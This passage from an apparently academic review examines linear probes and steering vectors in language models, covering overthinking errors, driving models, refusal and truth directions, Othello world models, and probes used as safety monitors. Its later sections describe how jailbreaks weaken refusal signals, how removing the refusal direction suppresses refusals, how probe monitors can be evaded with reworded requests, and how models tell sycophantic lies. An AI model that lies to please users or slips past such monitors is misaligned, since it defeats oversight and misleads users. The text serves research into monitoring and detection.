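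More than 99 percent of wrong answers were longer than 200 tokens, so the length rule has almost no effect. The label depends on how often the model gets the question right, not on what went wrong in a particular answer. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt and fails purely at random. Ten attempts would include at least six right answers and at least one wrong one 86 percent of the time, and the wrong ones would count as overthinking. In Liu's data, the model was right 78.3 percent of the time on questions with this label.

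Liu says explicitly that "overthinking" describes a pattern across samples, not an internal mechanism. But the word suggests that the model reasons its way out of a correct answer, and the evidence for that is weak. Longer answers to these questions were somewhat less often right (a correlation of −0.164), but this could also happen if the model writes more on questions it was already likely to get wrong. The language model that sorted the errors was not given the "overthinking" answers, so they may contain the same factual mistakes as other answers.

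Liu trained a probe on the activation at the last token of each wrong answer to tell overthinking from other errors. The probe's ordinary accuracy was 71.6 percent, which the paper's summary mislabels as balanced accuracy. Always answering "not overthinking" would score 66.7 percent. The balanced accuracy was 62.3 percent, because the probe recognized 90 percent of the other errors but only 34 percent of the overthinking ones. The difference from chance is statistically very reliable, but the probe misses two thirds of the failures it is supposed to explain.

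Since the label depends on the question's success rate, the probe might simply detect difficulty. Liu's evidence against this is that a probe at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer, had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4 percent. The fair comparison is with 62.3 percent, not the 71.6 percent that Liu uses, so the answer adds about 8 points. Those points could still reflect difficulty, which may become easier to detect once the model has tried to answer.

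Liu tested 29 ways of steering on 1,273 new questions, using mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and combinations of directions. None raised accuracy significantly. Steering with vectors specific to each error type changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along the direction shared by all three error types lowered it by 12.1 points. The same code successfully steered the model toward refusal, so the null results are not due to broken code.

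These tests are weaker evidence about overthinking than the number of configurations suggests. Liu measured accuracy on all questions, most of which do not involve overthinking, and ran the model with much less randomness than when collecting the errors. In a separate comparison, the model answered most of the questions labeled as overthinking correctly at this lower setting, so few such errors were left to repair. Liu also repeated one test on 300 questions at the original level of randomness, and steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. But this test scored the majority of three answers, which already corrects most errors of this type. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, the majority of three answers will be right about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy on single answers also fell, by 7.9 points, so at least the drop in accuracy is probably real.

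Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (131 answers became right and 177 became wrong). On a smaller set of questions, removing a random direction raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points across ten directions. Liu considers two interpretations equally consistent with the data. The direction may overlap with computations the model needs for the task, so that removing it damages them, or the direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning.

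A third possibility is that the projection itself did damage by moving activations to an unusual position along the direction. The summary calls the method LEACE, but Liu used plain projection, which can have this effect. The random controls don't rule this out, because they match the number of directions removed but not the size of the change.

Liu supports the idea of overlap with a "specificity ratio", the share of a vector's squared length that is perpendicular to the average of the three error vectors. The ratio is 0.119 for overthinking and 0.999 for refusal, and Liu suggests that a high ratio may indicate that steering will work. However, the average did not include the refusal vector. A random vector with 4,096 entries would also be almost perpendicular to the average and score about 0.9998, yet random vectors rarely steer anything. When Liu included refusal in the average, the ratio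 rose to 0.335 for overthinking and fell to 0.851 for refusal.

One intervention did raise accuracy. Liu trained a small neural network to move the activations of overthinking answers toward the average of correct ones, and applied it at layer 16 while the model answered. Accuracy rose from 66.8 to 69.7 percent (2.8 points before rounding). The intervention corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct answers wrong (p = 0.025). This suggests that an edit that depends on the current activation can raise accuracy when a fixed vector cannot. But this is a single result, and accuracy without any intervention ranged from 64.0 to 67.4 percent across runs. Liu does not report whether the corrected answers were overthinking errors, or whether a network trained on shuffled labels would have helped as much.

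Majority voting over ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. By definition, it corrects every question labeled as overthinking in the data used to assign that label. We would expect this if many of these errors are unlucky samples, and explaining it requires no theory about the activations.

### Perceptual and cognitive failure in driving models

Some researchers use probes to locate and explain a model's failures. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tested five small models that take images and text, one of them in two versions. They used a driving simulator to make images that differed in only one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on. This rules out many of the confounds in the triage data. They asked the models about the images and trained probes on the models' activations.

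Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish two types of failure. In a *perceptual failure*, a linear probe cannot read the answer from the last layer. In a *cognitive failure*, it can, but the model still answers wrongly. The table shows percent accuracy on the blinker question at a distance of 5 meters. For the second column, the prompt listed the possible answers. For the third, it did not, and they compared the probabilities the model gave to "left" and "right".

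| Model | Answers listed | Answers not listed | Probe at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5 | 50 | 50 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100 | 52 | 99.9 |
| VST, supervised training only | 58 | 50 | 98.1 |
| VST, with reinforcement learning | 81 | 50 | 99.7 |
| DriveFusionQA | 50 | 53 | 89.2 |

InternVL3.5 is the clearest example of a cognitive failure. But Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL fell from perfect accuracy to chance when the prompt no longer listed the answers. Whether a model has a cognitive failure therefore depends partly on the prompt.

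At the last layer, the model's output and the probe are both linear classifiers. The model answers "left" or "right" according to the sign of (u_L − u_R)·h, where u_L and u_R are the output layer's fixed weights for the two words. The probe uses weights that Theodoridis and colleagues fitted to 800 labeled images from the simulator. A large gap in accuracy between the two shows that the fixed weights are poorly suited to these images, or that one word has a constant advantage, as "yes" did in Qwen3-0.6B. A model that always gave the same answer would have an accuracy of exactly 50 percent.

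Theodoridis and colleagues found some evidence for such an explanation. They trained a classifier on the models' output logits and restricted it to a few tokens. In many cases, it nearly closed the gap by using variants of the answer words, such as "tw" for "two". In those cases, the correct answer may have lost because its probability was split among several spellings. In other cases, the classifier found nothing useful or relied on unrelated tokens, so split probability is at most part of the explanation.

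Theodoridis and colleagues also steered the models along the probes' directions while the models described an image. For most models and properties other than orientation, this often changed the description as intended. InternVL3.5 switched to the other blinker in 26 of the 31 descriptions that had named the original one. But the researchers counted steering as successful if any of the strengths they tried worked, and they did not steer the models on the questions the models had failed. The directions can evidently influence what the models write, but we do not know whether steering along them would correct a cognitive failure.

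The term "perceptual failure" can also mislead, because a better camera or vision component would not necessarily fix the failure. Even at 5 meters, the models were close to chance at telling which way a pedestrian was walking (45 to 53 percent), and last-layer probes reached only 60 to 67 percent. But probes that kept the left and right halves of the image separate could partly decode the direction from the middle layers of the vision component, especially in two of the models. The information became less accessible in later layers, and Theodoridis and colleagues identify the language component as the main bottleneck for orientation at short distances.

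### Probes that read a decision already made

When researchers label activations by whether the model succeeded, a probe trained on those labels may detect the answer the model is about to give. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, warn that such probes may decode the model's "output commitment" instead of its reasoning.

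Two-option tasks show why. Let a be the model's answer and y the correct one, each +1 or −1. The success label is then

s = a·y

If the correct answer y is nearly always +1, the model succeeds almost exactly when its answer a is +1, so a probe for success can read the model's decision. If the model nearly always answers +1, it succeeds almost exactly when y is +1, so the probe can read the type of question. For neither a nor y to predict success by itself, both answers must be about equally common among the model's choices and among the correct answers, and all four combinations of a and y must occur.

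Yuan and Vlachos studied a model at one of these extremes, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to decide whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. The model answered "entailment" for all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Alice" after "Alice is married to Bob". Its successes and failures therefore came from different types of question with different correct answers, so a probe could separate them without detecting anything about why the model fails.

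Adding a steering vector built from the same contrast at layer 13 raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent on the types of question that the model got wrong. But on 500 questions whose correct answer was "entailment", it lowered accuracy from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model now called 298 of them contradictions. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the logit of the desired label gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering had its full effect when applied only at the final label and no effect when applied only during the written reasoning, so the vector changed the label without changing the reasoning that was supposed to lead to it.

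Yuan and Vlachos's table of steering strengths is hard to reconcile with their claim that no strength restores the contradictions without damaging the entailments. The table shows 100 percent accuracy on the full benchmark for unrestricted steering at strengths between 0.25 and 1, and accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength they used. Their evidence that the vector acts on the label is still good, but the claim that it must always do damage is not settled.

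### What would support a failure explanation

An explanation of failure should predict which cases fail. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) shows that a probe can detect errors almost perfectly and still may not predict which ones cause failures. The researchers gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong intermediate result in the conversation. Probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting which errors would lead to a wrong final answer. If a model represents the error equally well when it recovers and when it fails, that representation alone cannot explain why it fails in some cases and not others.

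The explanation should also lead to an intervention that repairs the predicted failures. Researchers have to build the intervention on one set of cases and test it on another, and they should report results for the failures it targets separately from the rest. For example, if Liu's overthinking direction had a specific role, correcting it should reduce overthinking errors more than errors on questions where the model lacks the relevant facts.

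The intervention also has to preserve answers that were already right, including in cases that call for the opposite answer. Suppose a vector makes a triage model recommend urgent care in 20 percent of the cases where it previously did not. It would fix 20 percent of the missed hazards and leave correct urgent-care recommendations unchanged, but it would also raise false alarms in 20 percent of the harmless cases that the model had handled correctly. Some damage may be acceptable if the gains are larger. The threshold correction by Villuri and colleagues must turn some correct "yes" answers into "no", but it raised overall accuracy by 31 points on logical structures they had not used to fit it.

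Finally, the intervention has to do better than controls that could produce the same improvement without the proposed mechanism. The simplest control is a second run with no intervention, since some failures will disappear by chance. As in any steering test, researchers also need to try a random direction with the same side effects. They need to try adding a constant to the answer's logit as well, to check whether the intervention only favors one label. For a learned edit like Liu's neural network, they need to compare it with the same network trained on shuffled labels.

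## Where separability is enough, and where causal tests confirmed it

Some directions that researchers found by comparing two classes of activations later passed causal tests. The best-known concern refusals in chat models, the board in a network trained on the game Othello, and the truth of simple statements. Other probes don't need such a test, because their users only want a prediction.

### Refusal

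Chat models usually decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The difference at each layer and token position gave one candidate direction. They chose among the candidates by causal effect, not by how well they separated the classes. On a validation set, removing the direction had to reduce refusals of harmful requests, adding it had to cause refusals of harmless ones, and the model's other behavior had to change as little as possible.

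The chosen directions had the same effects on new instructions. Removing them reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding them made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Each test rules out an explanation that the other leaves open. A direction that steers the model only through a dormant pathway would fail the removal test, and damage caused by removing the direction would not explain why adding it produces fluent refusals.

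Arditi and colleagues took harmful and harmless instructions from different datasets, so the mean difference in activations probably includes differences in phrasing, like those that misled the probes for harmful requests described earlier. The interventions show that at least part of the direction controls refusal. The models also refused nearly all the harmful instructions, so the data could not distinguish a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal.

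To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful instructions tended to lie closer to those for other harmful instructions, and the activations for refused harmless instructions closer to those for other harmless ones. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt and after the markers that end the user's turn, the activations tended to lie closer to those for other instructions that received the same response, whether acceptance or refusal. The activations therefore reflect the content of the request at the first position and the model's response at the second.

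Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues then asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether each harmless instruction could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which a general push toward refusing would not do. Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". The second result is weaker evidence that the model's judgment of harmfulness stayed the same, because a refusal might also begin with "No".

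Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond a chatbot's abilities and questions with missing information. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions are geometrically distinct.

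These similarities are hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 directions use the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the average activations for two categories and for the benign prompts are all equally far apart. The three points then form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if the categories have nothing else in common.

The interventions are more informative. Steering along any of the directions raised refusal rates for both harmful and benign prompts to nearly 100 percent, where differences between the directions would be hard to detect. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together suppressed refusals broadly. "A single direction"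 therefore fairly describes how these models refuse harmful requests, but not all of their refusals.

### Othello and the wrong labels

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, never the board or the rules, but its most probable next move was illegal just 0.01 percent of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still just 0.02 percent when they left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data.

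Li and colleagues then probed the network for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7 percent, compared with 25.5 percent on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

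*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", and linear probes then classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly.

Simple algebra explains why linear probes failed on the original color labels. Let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is "mine" if s·t = +1. Suppose the activations contain s·t along some direction. A high value means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. Over a whole game the value is roughly uncorrelated with color, so a linear probe can barely use it to predict color. A nonlinear probe can combine the value with t to recover s. A linear probe trained only on Black's turns would also have succeeded, because "black" and "mine" are the same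 label on those turns.

To test whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues edited one square at a time by adding the probe's vector for the square's new state at every layer. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. The table gives the average number of errors per position over 1,000 positions.

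| Edit | No intervention | Edit based on a nonlinear probe | Adding the linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's color | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is unusually strong evidence because the rules of the game determine exactly what each edit should do. A general disturbance might change the network's moves, but it would be unlikely to produce the exact set that is legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues' earlier edits, which adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched the intended board, worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

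However, the board only partly explains the network's moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves was often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues, such as which squares are empty, may be enough when few are left. Edits in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board alongside other ways of finding legal moves.

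The decoding result also extends to other architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99 percent accuracy.

### Truth and negation

True statements tend to be probable text, so a probe for truth might only detect probability. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) dealt with this confound by using negations. Among statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. With "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gave the right country's name a higher probability, even though that name now made the statement false.

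Training on statements and their opposites made probes generalize better. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labeled more than 95 percent of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on data where truth and probability conflict, so the activations contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

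Marks and Tegmark then used patching to find the tokens that affect whether the model labels a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". One important group was at the end of the statement, including its final punctuation. They added each probe's direction to the activations at these tokens for false statements about Spanish vocabulary and subtracted it for true ones. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

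| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

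The mean difference for likely text was surprisingly effective at making false statements count as true. Truth and log-probability correlate at 0.95 in the vocabulary statements, so this test cannot fully separate them. Intervening on negated statements would have been a better test. The best evidence for a distinct truth direction is in the last column, where the mean difference for truth had an effect of 0.95 and the one for likely text only 0.27.

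The comparison between methods is also uneven because the vectors can differ in length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would produce the same output from its own probe as the average activation for true statements. For logistic regression, this gives the projection of the mean difference onto the probe's weights, which is shorter than the mean difference unless the two are parallel. Some of the mean difference's advantage may therefore come from a larger change to the activations, although Sadeghi and Becker later found a similar advantage over the best-separating probes when side effects were equal.

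Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Let y be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Apart from an average that depends on p, their model of the activation is

h = y·g + y·p·q + noise

where g is a general truth direction and q a direction whose meaning reverses with negation. Affirmative statements separate along g + q, and negated ones along g − q. A mean difference from affirmative statements is therefore proportional to g + q, and how well it works on negated statements depends on

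(g + q)·(g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

If q is longer than g, the probe systematically classifies true negated statements as false. If q and g are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves g. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this idea that was 94 percent accurate on simple statements and 95 percent at detecting lies in more realistic scenarios.

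The relative sizes of the two components vary by layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements about cities but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38 percent of the variance related to truth and g for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, g became dominant and the probes generalized to negated statements, as the formula predicts.

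How well truth probes work also depends on the kind of statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on single facts carried over to pairs of facts joined by "and", but on three topics they carried over less well to pairs joined by "or". Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and break down when the model has to compute and keep intermediate results, as in arithmetic or in counting how many listed cities are in Germany. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions.

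Lying is even harder to detect with probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth, such as facts about the world or about fictional stories, also worked well on the other four. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, which Ying and colleagues interpret as evidence of a general truth direction.

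A joint probe could succeed even if the model has no direction common to the things it detects. For example, if factual truth varies along a direction a₁ and sycophantic lying along a perpendicular direction a₂, the probe w = a₁ + a₂ detects both. One of the datasets reverses the usual labels, counting a true statement as a lie because the prompt asked for dishonesty, so a probe that works both there and on ordinary facts must detect more than factual truth. The steering results are consistent with this interpretation, since steering along directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly less confident.

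### What the three cases share

In all three cases, researchers compared the property with its most likely substitute on examples where the two differ: harmful requests that the model accepts, black discs on White's turns, and improbable true statements. When they intervened on examples they had not used to find the direction, the effects were also specific and followed from the property.

Removal tests gave less uniform evidence than addition tests, and only the refusal direction clearly passed both. In Othello, pushing a square toward "empty" replaces one board state with another, so it does not test what the network would do without information about that square. In the earlier experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, removing a whole truth direction changed 18 percent of answers, which suggests that the direction matters but is far from the only influence.

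These conclusions also hold only for the models and data tested. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, property and dataset. The black-and-white probes show why the property must be specified, as does the reversal between early and middle layers for the layer.

### When a prediction is enough

A probe can be useful without any causal claim if people act on its score directly. A company might flag risky inputs, a chatbot might decline to answer when a probe predicts an error, or a hospital might send high-scoring messages to a nurse. The chain that matters is then

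property → activation → probe score → action

It makes no difference whether the model uses the activation to produce its output. A linear probe also needs little compute, because the model has already computed the activation and scoring it takes only a few thousand multiplications.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the decisions it supports, including whether it does better than standard alternatives. For a probe used as a monitor, the alternatives include a text-only classifier and asking the model directly. If one of them does as well, the probe's access to activations adds nothing except perhaps a saving in compute.

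Some confounds are harmless for these purposes. A probe that detects only question difficulty cannot explain why a model makes medical errors, but it may still be good enough for deciding when the model should abstain, as long as difficulty continues to predict errors on the questions the model receives.

A signal close to the model's decision may be a poor choice for a monitor. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. A monitor based on the refusal signal would tend to miss the harmful requests that the model was about to accept, so they built their detector, Latent Guard, on the harmfulness signal. With Qwen2, it detected 75 percent of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate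 model trained to detect unsafe content.

A monitor's threshold has to keep working on inputs that differ from the training data. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless inputs and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1 percent of harmless inputs and 95 percent of harmful ones. If a new chat format raises all scores by 1, the false-positive rate rises to 9 percent. If it lowers them by 1, the monitor catches only 75 percent of harmful inputs. The AUROC is 0.998 in all three cases.

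A probe can keep a high AUROC after a change of format and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. The AUROC was 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B. If the scores for positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1 percent false-positive rate would catch 83 percent of positives for Qwen but only 37 percent for Llama. At the AUROC of 0.55 that Ying and colleagues found for sycophantic lies, it would catch less than 2 percent.

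A probe that relies on a cue with no causal role can fail even more abruptly. Suppose 95 percent of harmful requests in the training data are short commands, while only 5 percent of harmless ones are. A probe that detects short commands catches 95 percent of the harmful requests, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If people then put harmful requests inside longer stories, so that only 20 percent are still short commands, the probe catches only 20 percent, even though the model and the harm are the same. A probe for the harmful content itself would be harder to evade this way, because the model has to process that content to give a useful answer.

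To prepare for such changes, researchers can add the new kinds of case to the training data, as Ying and colleagues did with sycophantic lies, but they need labeled examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that fitting its truth probe requires labeled deceptive answers, which a monitor's developers may not have if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving. If all the available answers are honest, what the model says is completely confounded with what is true.

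Ying and colleagues found that the similarity between two probes predicts almost perfectly how well one of them carries over to another dataset (R² = 0.98). They measured similarity as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, with the second probe trained on data of that kind. This result is unsurprising, because the second probe is nearly perfect and a probe whose scores agree with it will also do well. The measure helps explain failures, but developers can't use it to predict them because computing it requires labels they lack.

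Further training can alter the activations a monitor depends on. Ying and colleagues trained probes for ordinary truth on two Llama models and used them to detect sycophantic lies. Probes trained on the base versions, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, reached an AUROC of 0.74, while probes trained the same way on the chat versions reached only 0.62 and 0.59. But Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same after they trained models to accept harmful instructions. Developers cannot know beforehand which outcome to expect, so they have to retest a monitor after each update to the model.

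Operators also have to keep measuring the monitor's errors in use. Reviewing the flagged cases shows how many alarms are false, but not how many harmful cases the monitor missed. To estimate those, reviewers have to label a random sample of the cases it did not flag. If harmful cases are rare, reviewers must either label a large sample or sample more heavily from cases just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.
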